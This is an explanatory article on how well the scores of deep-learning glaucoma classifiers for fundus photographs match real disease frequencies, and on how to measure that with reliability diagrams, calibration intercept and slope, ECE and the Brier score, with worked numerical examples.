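# Calibration of deep-learning glaucoma classifiers on fundus photographs, and what miscalibration does to clinical decisions

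## What a glaucoma classifier outputs, and when its score is a probability

A deep-learning glaucoma classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph of the back of the eye (the fundus) and outputs a score between 0 and 1. People often read the score as the probability that the eye has glaucoma, which is justified only if the classifier is calibrated. In a calibrated classifier, scores match observed frequencies, so about 20% of eyes that score 0.2 have the disease. A classifier can separate diseased from healthy eyes very well and still be poorly calibrated, and this affects referrals when a clinic uses the score to decide who sees a specialist.

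Glaucoma is a progressive loss of retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres carry signals from the eye to the brain, and the vision loss it causes is permanent. *Progress in the Synthesis of Evidence in Glaucoma* (Piyasena, Virgili and Azuara-Blanco, 2026) cites an estimate of 80.5 million people with the disease in 2024, rising to nearly 187 million by 2060. Early glaucoma has no symptoms, so a large share of people with the disease do not know they have it.

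### What the photograph shows and omits

Nerve fibres leave the eye at the optic disc, which appears in a fundus photograph as a pale, roughly round patch. The disc has a hollow in its middle, called the cup, surrounded by a rim of nerve tissue. As fibres die, the rim thins and the cup grows, so the cup-to-disc ratio rises. Phene, Dunn and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning and Glaucoma Specialists*, had specialists grade photographs and examined which features were associated with a decision to refer. A vertical cup-to-disc ratio of 0.7 or more had the strongest association, followed by a notch in the rim and a visible defect in the nerve fibre layer around the disc. Some healthy eyes also have such features.

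A fundus photograph lacks much of the information an ophthalmologist uses to diagnose glaucoma. It does not include the pressure inside the eye, the patient's family history, the result of a visual field test (which maps where the patient can see), or the thickness of the nerve fibre layer, which optical coherence tomography (OCT) measures. Doctors consider these together, often over several visits.

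Fundus photographs are still attractive for screening because they are cheap and programmes for diabetic eye disease already take them. Piyasena and colleagues report that high-income countries do not recommend screening the whole population for glaucoma because the disease is too uncommon, the tests are imperfect and screening is poor value for money. Clinicians mostly find cases by chance, when someone comes in about something else. Software that reads existing photographs might pick out the few people who need a full examination, without a specialist having to look at every image.

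### From photograph to category

Phene and colleagues at Google built a fairly typical network. It takes a single photograph at 587 by 587 pixels and uses a standard image-recognition architecture, trained on 86,618 graded photographs. It outputs four numbers that sum to one, for "no glaucoma", "low-risk suspect", "high-risk suspect" and "likely glaucoma". The two highest grades count as referable glaucoma, which means the optic disc looks worrying enough to send the person for a full examination.

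Many classifiers have a single output instead. The last layer combines the features the network has extracted from the image into a logit, z, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1+e^-z), turns z into a score between 0 and 1. If an image gives z = −1.2, its score is 1/(1+e^1.2), or about 0.23. The logit is the log odds of the score. In this example, the odds are 0.23/0.77, or about 0.30, and the natural logarithm of 0.30 is about −1.2. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives about 0.95.

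A threshold then turns the score into a category. A clinic that refers everyone scoring 0.2 or higher would send the patient whose eye scored 0.23 to a specialist, but a clinic with a threshold of 0.5 would not.

The sigmoid guarantees that a classifier's output lies between 0 and 1, but not that it is a probability of disease. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out that the usual training objective reaches its minimum, in expectation, only when the outputs equal the true probabilities. They also found that the outputs of large image networks were far from those probabilities. Some glaucoma systems are not trained to output a probability of disease at all. G-RISK, which Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2023) tested on thirteen datasets in *A generalizable deep learning regression model for automated glaucoma screening*, was trained to reproduce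 a specialist's estimate of the vertical cup-to-disc ratio. Its output also lies between 0 and 1, and one can put a threshold on it in the same way.

### Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and AUC

Almost every evaluation reports sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with glaucoma whom the classifier refers, and specificity is the share of people without glaucoma whom it does not refer. In a meta-analysis of deep-learning studies, Lee (2025) found a pooled sensitivity of 0.92 and a pooled specificity of 0.93 for fundus photographs. Results were better on data from the developers' own source than on outside data.

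At those pooled figures, in a population of 10,000 people of whom 293 have glaucoma, the classifier refers 270 of the 293 and 679 of the 9,707 who are healthy. Of the 949 people referred, 270 (28%) have the disease. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). Piyasena and colleagues give a similar calculation for an OCT test with 79% sensitivity and 92% specificity, where the PPV is about 23%. PPV is more useful to a referred patient than sensitivity or specificity, because those two are defined for people whose diagnosis is known, and nobody has a diagnosis at screening. PPV also depends heavily on how common the disease is, which the section on new sites discusses.

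All three need a threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by 100 would not change it, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

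### Calibration is a separate matter from ranking

Write Y = 1 if the eye has glaucoma and Y = 0 if it does not. A score is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p

for every value p that the classifier outputs. In words, of all the eyes that get the score p, a fraction p have glaucoma. Van Calster and colleagues call this moderate calibration. They also describe a stronger kind, in which the probabilities are right for every combination of patient characteristics, and consider it practically unachievable.

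Discrimination, which the AUC measures, is how well the scores rank diseased eyes above healthy ones. An invented example with ten eyes shows how this differs from calibration. Two classifiers, A and B, both give the same five eyes lower scores and the other five higher scores.

| Eyes | With glaucoma | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower five | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Upper five | 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

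There are 25 pairs of one diseased and one healthy eye. The diseased eye scores higher in 16 of them, the two tie in 8, and the healthy eye scores higher in 1. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80 for both A and B. But only A's scores can be read as probabilities. One in five of the eyes it scores at 0.20 has glaucoma, as do four in five of those it scores at 0.80. B gives 0.60 to a group in which only one in five eyes has glaucoma. (Ten eyes are too few to show this in practice, so imagine that each stands for a thousand.) A clinic that refers at 0.5 would refer five eyes with A and all ten with B.

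G-RISK, a real classifier, behaves much like B. It ranked cases very well, with an AUC of 0.976 in an Australian population study and 0.984 in a German one. But in the datasets with more than 5,000 cases, its most common score was around 0.45, while glaucoma prevalence ranged from about 1% to 5%. Hemelings and colleagues report that scores up to about 0.7 overpredict the risk. This is hardly a defect given what the network learned to estimate, but anyone who read 0.45 as a 45% risk would greatly overestimate the chance of glaucoma.

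*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (Sourav, Miti and Mony, 2026) is a more troubling case, because its outputs were meant as class probabilities. The study adapted RETFound, a network pretrained on a very large collection of retinal images, to photographs from Bangladesh and tested it on REFUGE, a public dataset from elsewhere. It classified an eye as glaucomatous if the network gave glaucoma a higher probability than healthy, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 once the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The AUC was 0.816. Sensitivity was 0.988 and specificity 0.081, so the rule flagged 79 of the 80 diseased eyes and about 662 of the 720 healthy ones. All the flagged eyes had rescaled scores above 0.5. If those scores had been calibrated, more than half of the flagged eyes would have had glaucoma, but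 only about 11% did. A different system in the same study had nearly the same AUC, 0.807, and a specificity of 0.238.

A classifier can also be calibrated without being able to discriminate. A program that gave everyone in the German study a score of 0.0108, the prevalence there, whatever their photograph showed, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to refer.

### For which eyes, and for which diagnosis

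The network determines neither the population over which the probability in the formula is taken nor Y, which depends on who decided that an eye has glaucoma and how. It therefore makes little sense to call a network calibrated without specifying both.

Phene and colleagues tested one network against three reference standards. In the first dataset, panels of specialists graded the same photographs as the network; 18% were positive, and the AUC was 0.945. In the second, from a screening programme for veterans with diabetes, the labels came from glaucoma and referral codes in the medical record; 9% were positive, and the AUC was 0.855. In the third, from a glaucoma clinic in New Delhi, the labels came from a full examination with visual fields and OCT; 82% were positive, and the AUC was 0.881. The populations differed as well as the reference standards, so these figures do not isolate the effect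 of either. Read as a probability, a score of 0.3 would be the chance of a different event in each dataset: that specialists would find the photograph worrying, that the patient's record contains a relevant code, or that a full examination would lead to a diagnosis or suspicion of glaucoma. The team describe their predictions as "not diagnostic for glaucoma" and claim only to assess how the disc looks.

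In PAPILA, a Spanish dataset of 488 eyes, doctors labelled 87 eyes as glaucoma and 68 as suspect. The share of positive eyes is 31.8% if suspects count as positive and 17.8% if they count as negative. Calibrated scores must average to the share of positives, so no classifier could be calibrated for both definitions with the same scores.

Doctors also disagree about individual photographs. In *Rethinking Glaucoma Calibration*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by averaging the labels of about three ophthalmologists per sample and training on the result. That seems sensible, but it changes what an ideal score means. A score of 0.67 would then mean that two out of three ophthalmologists would label the photograph as glaucoma, which is not quite the same as a two-in-three chance of disease.

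Calibration also depends on whether a score is for an eye or a person. In the Australian study, 2.1% of eyes and 2.9% of participants had glaucoma. Hemelings and colleagues gave each participant the higher of their two eyes' scores, and that participant-level score needs its own calibration check.

### A frequency in a group

Suppose a patient's eye has a score of 0.2 from a classifier that is calibrated for the patient's population. The score is the frequency of glaucoma among eyes with that score in that population. If the patient's mother had glaucoma, the patient also belongs to a smaller group with a score of 0.2 and an affected parent. Glaucoma is probably more common in that group, but the network could not take this into account because the photograph does not show family history. One person belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency, which philosophers call the reference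 class problem. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) conclude from this problem that truly individual risks do not exist.

A score can also be calibrated for a whole population but too high or too low for groups within it. Suppose 1,000 eyes have a score of 0.2, and half of them are very short-sighted. If 50 of the short-sighted eyes and 150 of the others have glaucoma, the score matches the overall frequency of 20%, but it is too high for the short-sighted eyes (10%) and too low for the others (30%).

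Barreñada and colleagues measured how much one person's risk estimate depends on modelling choices that users never see. They built 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, varying the method, the definitions and the hospital that supplied the data, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. Even among models trained on 10,000 patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 0.39 on average, while the average AUC stayed above 0.9. These models used six clinical measurements rather than photographs, so the figure may not apply to glaucoma. The researchers do not think this variation makes such models useless, because a decision rule can benefit a population without determining each person's risk precisely.

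### Probability of glaucoma versus confidence

Papers on calibration often use another definition. Guo and colleagues define a network's confidence as the probability it gives to the class it picks, and they call the network calibrated if, for example, 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. *CalCErt* (2026), a paper on medical image classification, uses the same definition. With two classes, confidence is the larger of the score and one minus the score. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 therefore both give a confidence of 0.9, the first for "healthy" and the second for "glaucoma".

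In screening, where most eyes are healthy, the two definitions can come far apart. Here is an invented example with 1,000 eyes.

| Score | Class picked | Eyes | With glaucoma | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Healthy | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| 0.9 | Glaucoma | 100 | 18 | 18 |

All 1,000 predictions have a confidence of 0.9, and 900 of them are correct, so confidence is perfectly calibrated. But only 18 of the 100 eyes with a glaucoma score of 0.9 have glaucoma. Confidence is still calibrated overall because 882 of the 900 "healthy" predictions are correct.

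The score from a classifier with a single sigmoid output should be compared with the frequency of the positive class, as *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) explains, and Jeong and colleagues define calibration for glaucoma this way. Some papers don't make clear whether they used this comparison or compared confidence, the probability assigned to the predicted class, with accuracy. With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so a calibration plot with nothing to the left of 0.5 probably shows confidence. A confidence plot does not show what fraction of the eyes that score 0.9 have glaucoma.

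## Checking calibration on a test set

Checking calibration requires a test set of photographs that were not used in training, each with the network's score and a diagnosis from the reference standard. The evaluator compares the scores with how often glaucoma occurred. This comparison needs more than one measure, because each misses errors that another detects.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes four levels of calibration, from loosest to strictest. Mean calibration only requires the average score to equal the prevalence. Weak calibration also requires the scores to have about the right spread, neither too close to 0 and 1 nor too close to the prevalence. The other two levels, defined earlier, are moderate calibration, which applies to each score, and strong calibration, which applies to every combination of patient characteristics. As *Recalibration Methods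 for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* explains, a classifier that reaches one level also reaches the looser ones. A classifier that fails at the mean level therefore fails at all four.

The following invented test set has 1,000 eyes, of which 100 have glaucoma. To keep the arithmetic short, the network outputs only five different scores. The intervals are 95% Wilson confidence intervals for a proportion.

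| Score | Eyes | With glaucoma | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.005–0.020 |
| 0.3 | 120 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.02–0.10 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.08–0.26 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.24–0.50 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.76–0.92 |

This network ranks eyes well, with an AUC of 0.93.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, has the score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of glaucoma on the vertical axis. Real scores are continuous, so the evaluator groups them into bins and plots one point per bin, at the bin's mean score and its share of diseased eyes. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. In the example, all five points lie below the diagonal, so every score is too high. The error is largest at a score of 0.5, where 15% of eyes have glaucoma. The interval includes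 the score only at 0.9.

A reliability diagram is the best place to start because, unlike a single summary number, it shows which ranges of scores are too high or too low.

However, the usual diagram does not show how many eyes each point represents. *Calibrate* (2022), a paper on interactive tools for inspecting predicted probabilities, points out that two diagrams can look identical even when their calibration errors differ greatly. Suppose 700 eyes scored 0.5 and only 60 scored 0.1, but the observed frequency at each score stayed the same. The five points would not move, but the average gap between score and frequency would rise from 0.13 to 0.30. A histogram of the scores under the plot would show how many eyes received each score, preferably with separate bars for diseased and healthy eyes.

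Another option is to fit a smooth curve through the individual outcomes, which avoids bins but requires choosing how much to smooth. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) criticises the binned diagram because it changes with arbitrary choices, and replaces it with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as the score rises. The method merges neighbouring scores wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall, so the data determine the bins.

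A diagram for the whole test set can also hide groups with opposite errors, like the short-sighted eyes discussed earlier. Strong calibration is unattainable, but an evaluator can get closer to it by drawing separate diagrams for groups that matter, such as each camera or age band. Van Calster and colleagues did this for premenopausal and postmenopausal women when they tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant.

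### Calibration-in-the-large, intercept and slope

Calibration-in-the-large compares the mean score with the prevalence. In the example, the mean score is 0.234 and the prevalence is 0.100, so the scores predict 234 cases in a test set that contains 100. The ratio of observed to expected cases is 100/234, or 0.43. A ratio below 1 means the scores are too high on average.

The calibration intercept expresses the same error on the scale of log odds. The evaluator fits the model

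log odds of glaucoma = a + z

where z is the logit of the score and a is the only unknown. If the scores are right on average, a is 0. In the example a is −1.54. Since e^−1.54 is about 0.21, the best single correction multiplies everyone's odds by 0.21, which would turn a score of 0.5 into 0.18.

A second model also estimates a coefficient for the logit:

log odds of glaucoma = a′ + b × z

The coefficient b is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme (too high for high-risk eyes and too low for low-risk ones), and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. In the example, b is 1.46, with a 95% interval from 1.24 to 1.67. It exceeds 1 because the true risks are further apart than the scores. After the correction of −1.54 to every logit, the scores predict 16 cases among the 700 lowest-scoring eyes, where there were 7, and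 46 among the 70 highest-scoring eyes, where there were 60.

(Software that fits the second model also prints a′, here −1.63. This is the log odds of glaucoma for eyes that score 0.5, which is not the calibration intercept, and papers do not always make clear which of the two they give.)

Published models show both kinds of error. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 and a slope of 0.93, with an interval that included 1, so the spread of its predicted risks was about right. But the risks were too low. The intercept was 0.81, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues reports that a model for coronary artery disease did worse on new patients in Innsbruck. Its intercept was −1.04 and its slope 0.63, so its predicted risks were too high on average and also too extreme. This slope means that two patients whose predicted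 logits differ by 1 differ by only 0.63 in their actual log odds. Slopes below 1 are typical of models that have fitted the noise in their training data.

An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee moderate calibration. For example, in a test set of 300 eyes, 100 might score 0.2, 100 score 0.5 and 100 score 0.8, with glaucoma in 30, 30 and 90 of them respectively. The scores predict 150 cases, which is the actual number. The intercept is exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, because the errors at the two ends balance the error in the middle. But a reliability diagram would show that only 30% of the eyes that score 0.5 have glaucoma, the same proportion as among eyes that score 0.2.

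### Expected calibration error, in two versions

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For N eyes in bins k = 1, 2, and so on,

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |o_k − s_k|

where n_k is the number of eyes in the bin, o_k the share of them with glaucoma, and s_k their mean score. In the 1,000-eye example the five bins contribute 0.063, 0.030, 0.021, 0.017 and 0.003, so the ECE is 0.134.

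This ECE equals the mean score minus the prevalence, 0.234 − 0.100 = 0.134, because all five errors have the same sign. Here ECE adds nothing to calibration-in-the-large and omits the direction of the error. ECE is more useful when errors have opposite signs. In the 300-eye example, calibration-in-the-large shows no error, but ECE is (10 + 20 + 10)/300, or 0.133.

Many papers instead calculate ECE by comparing the confidence in each bin with the share of correct picks. If the network in the 1,000-eye example picks "glaucoma" at scores of 0.5 and above, its five scores become three levels of confidence.

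| Confidence | Eyes | Correct picks | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.021 |
| 0.7 | 170 | 132 | 0.78 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 770 | 753 | 0.98 | 0.060 |

The ECE falls from 0.134 to 0.094, although the network has not changed, because eyes with opposite errors now share a bin. At a confidence of 0.7, the network called 120 eyes healthy and 50 glaucomatous. Of the 120, 84 should be healthy at that confidence, but 114 are, an excess of 30. Of the 50, 35 should have glaucoma, but only 18 do, a shortfall of 17. The excess and shortfall partly cancel, so a combined error of 47 eyes shrinks to 13. At a confidence of 0.9, an error of 66 eyes shrinks to 60 in the same way. These two cancellations account for the entire drop in ECE.

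The confidence version can even give the wrong direction of miscalibration. The network overstates the risk of glaucoma at every score, but it appears underconfident because its average confidence over all 1,000 eyes is 0.842 and its accuracy is 0.894.

Papers therefore have to state which version they report. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) and *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) write the formula with the frequency of the positive class. *Evidential Deep Learning with conditional entropy for glaucoma detection* (Tan and Wang, 2026) uses accuracy and confidence. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) weights each bin by its width on the score axis instead of the number of eyes, which would give about 0.21 here. All four call the result a calibration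 error and abbreviate it to ECE. Only the version that uses the frequency of glaucoma and weights each bin by the number of eyes measures the average error in the scores as estimates of a patient's risk.

### Low ECE at low prevalence

A program that gives all 1,000 eyes the prevalence, 0.10, as their score has an ECE of zero in both versions, although it cannot tell which eyes have glaucoma. ECE alone would rank it above the network with an AUC of 0.93. When the disease is rare, a program can get a low ECE without using the prevalence at all. If 1% of eyes have glaucoma, a score of 0 for every eye gives an ECE of 0.01. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes the same problem in another field, where a model that is always highly confident can have a deceptively low ECE if most of its answers are right.

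Low prevalence can also hide miscalibration even in networks that rank eyes well, because ECE weights each bin by its size and nearly all the eyes are in the lowest bins. For example, a network could screen 10,000 people and give 9,800 of them a score of 0.005, of whom 49 have glaucoma, exactly as predicted. It gives the other 200 a score of 0.75, but only 50 of them have the disease. The ECE is 0.02 × 0.50, or 0.01, which looks excellent, even though scores are three times too high for the 200 people the programme would refer.

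The gaps in the upper bins are therefore worth reporting separately. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (2026) found much larger calibration errors for the positive class than for the negative class, however many bins it used. However, if an evaluator separates eyes by their true diagnosis, even perfectly calibrated scores will look badly calibrated, because every eye in the diseased group has glaucoma whatever its score.

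One model can rank its predictions by confidence better than another and still have a worse ECE. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared a single network with the average of two. The average was better at giving its wrong answers low confidence. It made no errors on the 73% of images where it was most confident, compared with 18% for the single network, but its ECE was worse, at 0.034 against 0.025.

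### The Brier score and a constant prediction

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (s_i − y_i)²

where s_i is the score of eye i, and y_i is 1 if the eye has glaucoma and 0 if not. A score of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the eye is diseased and 0.81 if it is healthy. In the 1,000-eye example the Brier score is 0.067. Lower is better.

The number means little until one compares it with a constant prediction. If everyone gets the prevalence π as their score, the Brier score is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. A Brier score of 0.02 sounds very good, but at a prevalence of 1% it is twice as bad as ignoring the photographs. The Brier skill, or scaled Brier score, includes the comparison:

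skill = 1 − Brier / (π(1 − π))

The Brier skill score is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for the constant prediction, and negative for anything worse than the constant one. The example network has a skill of 1 − 0.067/0.09, or 0.26. Unlike ECE, the Brier score ranks the network above the program that gives everyone 0.10. The Brier score is also strictly proper, meaning that the true probabilities score better on average than any others.

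Its weakness is that it mixes calibration with discrimination. When the scores take only a few values, one can separate the two:

Brier = Σ (n_k / N)(s_k − o_k)² + Σ (n_k / N) o_k(1 − o_k)

In the example, the two sums are 0.026 and 0.040. The first is due to miscalibration. The second is what would remain if each score were replaced by the frequency observed at that score, and it would be smaller for a network that separated the eyes better. Removing the first would raise the skill from 0.26 to 0.55, so miscalibration greatly reduces this network's skill. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same idea and measures calibration error as the amount by which the best possible correction of the scores would reduce the loss.

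The Brier score also does not account for the different consequences of missing a case of glaucoma and referring a healthy person. Including them requires a measure such as net benefit, which is better discussed with the consequences of wrong scores.

### Equal-width and equal-count bins

With continuous scores, both the diagram and ECE depend on how the scores are binned. Equal-width bins divide the scale evenly, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. In screening, the lowest bin may contain thousands of eyes and the upper ones only a handful each. Equal-count bins each contain the same number of eyes, so the points on the diagram are about equally well supported, but a bin may group very different scores.

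Five equal-count bins in the 1,000-eye example would contain 200 eyes each. The first three would contain only eyes that score 0.1. The top bin would combine scores from 0.3 to 0.9, with a mean score of 0.67 and an observed frequency of about 0.44. Combining these scores would hide that the scores of 0.9 are nearly right and the scores of 0.5 are far off, and these are the scores that matter for referral.

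Wide bins can also lower the ECE by combining errors of opposite sign, which cancel. In the 300-eye example, merging the eyes that score 0.5 with those that score 0.8 halves the ECE from 0.133 to 0.067, and using a single bin reduces it to zero. Narrow bins avoid this but contain fewer eyes, so their estimates are noisier.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated networks whose true calibration error they knew. Equal-count bins gave estimates closer to the truth than equal-width bins, although 15 equal-width bins were the most common choice in the literature. The best number of bins grew with the size of the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, later derived limits on the bias of the estimate for both kinds of bin and used them to find the number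 of bins that minimises it. For glaucoma, equal-count bins are probably the better choice for calculating ECE, provided the diagram shows the high scores in more detail.

The choice of bins can change whether a correction appears to improve calibration. Tan and Wang tested temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant, on RIM-ONE, a Spanish set of photographs with a test split of 146 images. Scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.062 to 0.056 with ten equal-width bins, but raised it from 0.048 to 0.056 with ten equal-count bins. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the test set is too small to detect any difference.

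Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues object that arbitrary bins let analysts distort their results, intentionally or not, and propose a method without bins. The evaluator sorts the eyes by score, subtracts each score from its outcome (0 or 1), and plots the running total divided by the number of eyes. The line stays roughly flat where the scores are right, falls where they are too high, and rises where they are too low. In the 1,000-eye example, it falls to −0.134. For a perfectly calibrated network with the same scores, the highest and lowest points of the line would be about 0.02 apart on average. The plot takes practice to read, and a clinician will find a reliability diagram easier.

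### Noise in small test sets

Even perfect scores do not match the observed frequencies exactly in a finite sample. If n eyes in a bin each have a probability p of glaucoma, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of sqrt(p(1 − p)/n). A normally distributed quantity lies on average sqrt(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean (π is the usual 3.14 here). The expected gap in a perfectly calibrated bin is therefore roughly

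sqrt(2p(1 − p)/(πn))

With four eyes and p = 0.2, this is 0.16. The approximation is rough for so few eyes, but the exact binomial answer is also 0.16. With 100 eyes it is 0.03, and halving that requires 400 eyes.

A test set can be small enough to leave only four images in each calibration bin. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi (2026) tested glaucoma classifiers on several public datasets and kept 20% of each for testing. One of these, DRISHTI-GS, has 101 images, so its test set would have about 20, and five equal-count bins would hold about four images each.

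ECE adds up absolute gaps, so the noise from different bins cannot cancel. If the network in the 1,000-eye example were perfectly calibrated, with the same scores and the same number of eyes at each, its ECE would still average 0.018, far below the measured 0.134. With 100 eyes in the same proportions, the average for perfect calibration would be almost 0.06. An ECE of 0.05 on 100 images is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, and hardly any evidence of good calibration. The RIM-ONE comparison has the same problem. With about 15 images in a bin and a confidence of 0.9, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.06, as large as the ECE values being compared.

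Roelofs and colleagues found that this bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. When the true gap is large, noise raises the estimate about as often as it lowers it, but when the true gap is zero, noise can only raise it. The bias also affects the choice of correction method. When they used the standard ECE to choose among three methods for each of ten networks, the choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three. With their own estimator, which uses as many equal-count bins as possible while the frequencies keep rising with the score, the choice matched for seven.

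Estimates of calibration error can still be too high on larger test sets if the true error is small. Berta and colleagues used test sets of about 900 to 10,000 cases and classifiers whose true error was typically around 0.012. Most estimators that fit the calibration curve and measured the gap on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets. Their alternative fits the correction on one part of the test set and measures the improvement on another, which gives an estimate that is, on average, at or below the true error.

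### Confidence intervals

The simplest general method for calculating a confidence interval for a calibration measure is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX. If the test set includes both eyes of some patients, the evaluator should draw patients rather than eyes. A patient's two eyes are not independent, so drawing eyes separately would make the interval too narrow.

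The bootstrap works well for the intercept, the slope and the Brier score. It is less suitable for ECE because each resample adds noise that pushes the value further up. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, using an estimator that corrects for this bias.

A simulation is easier to carry out. The computer draws a simulated diagnosis for every eye, using the eye's score as the probability of glaucoma, and then calculates the ECE for the whole test set. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of ECE values that a perfectly calibrated network would produce on this test set, and the evaluator can check whether the measured ECE lies outside it.

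On a reliability diagram, a confidence band around the curve shows where the true frequencies may lie. A consistency band around the diagonal shows how far the curve could stray by chance if the scores were perfectly calibrated. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses consistency bands by default because most readers want to know whether a departure from the diagonal could be due to chance. For a clinic deciding whether to rely on the scores, the confidence band seems more useful because it shows how large the error might be. In a small study, the curve can stay inside the consistency band even when the data are compatible with serious miscalibration.

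Older medical papers often report a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups the scores and gives a p-value for the hypothesis that they are calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it in both of their papers. The p-value does not measure the size or direction of the error. A miscalibrated model can pass in a small study because there is too little data to detect the problem, while a trivial discrepancy can make a model fail in a very large one.

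### What a report should contain

Most glaucoma studies still report only discrimination, according to Alhasson and colleagues. For predictive models in medicine generally, Van Calster and colleagues recommend the AUC, a smoothed calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of the scores for people with and without the disease. For the calibration part of a glaucoma study, a reader needs the following:

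- The number of eyes and of patients, how many have glaucoma, the reference standard, and whether a score applies to an eye or a person.
- A reliability diagram of the probability of glaucoma, with a confidence band and a histogram. The 2019 paper suggests at least 200 patients with the disease and 200 without for a precise curve, and accepts the intercept and slope alone in smaller studies.
- The mean score next to the prevalence, and the calibration intercept and slope with their intervals.
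- The Brier score next to that of a constant prediction on the same eyes.
- If the study reports ECE, whether it used the probability of glaucoma or confidence, the type and number of bins, and the value that a perfectly calibrated network would average on the same test set.

A table showing the number of eyes, the mean score and the number of eyes with glaucoma in each bin also helps, because readers can use it to calculate both versions of ECE and approximate the intercept, slope and Brier score, even if the paper includes none of them.

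## Why scores go wrong at a new site

Scores that match observed frequencies at one clinic often fail to match them at another. Sourav and colleagues list differences in camera, prevalence and labelling as the usual explanations for glaucoma models' poor results on outside data. Another cause is overconfidence, which a network already has when training ends. Each cause changes the reliability diagram differently, so the diagram gives some clue to the cause, although several usually act together.

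### Overconfidence from training

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. For one photograph, this loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A diseased eye with a logit of 3 has a score of 0.953 and a loss of 0.049. If the logit rises to 6, the score becomes 0.998 and the loss 0.002. Both scores classify the eye correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but the second loss is about 20 times smaller. The loss would reach zero only at an infinite logit.

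Training therefore keeps changing the network's weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs) after every training photograph is on the correct side of 0.5. Enlarging the weights can lower the loss further by moving the logits away from zero. This does no harm on the training photographs, but the network misclassifies some new photographs, and their logits move away from zero too. A diseased eye with a logit of −3 has a score of 0.047, and doubling the logit to −6 lowers the score to 0.002.

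Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, observed this in a standard image network trained to recognise everyday objects over 350 passes through its data. After pass 150, the training loss kept falling while the test loss rose. Misclassified test images accounted for the whole rise, and the ECE rose with it. This may be why Guo and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights affects calibration. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) reports that logits grow during training even for images unlike any in the training data, so a photograph from an unfamiliar camera can get an extreme score.

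Network size probably doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident even when the model is correct and there are many more cases than parameters.

On a reliability diagram for the probability of glaucoma, overconfidence makes the curve too flat, so it lies above the diagonal at low scores and below it at high scores. If every logit is twice what it should be, the calibration slope is 0.5. The actual probability of glaucoma is then 81% at a score of 0.95, 19% at a score of 0.05, and 50% at a score of 0.5.

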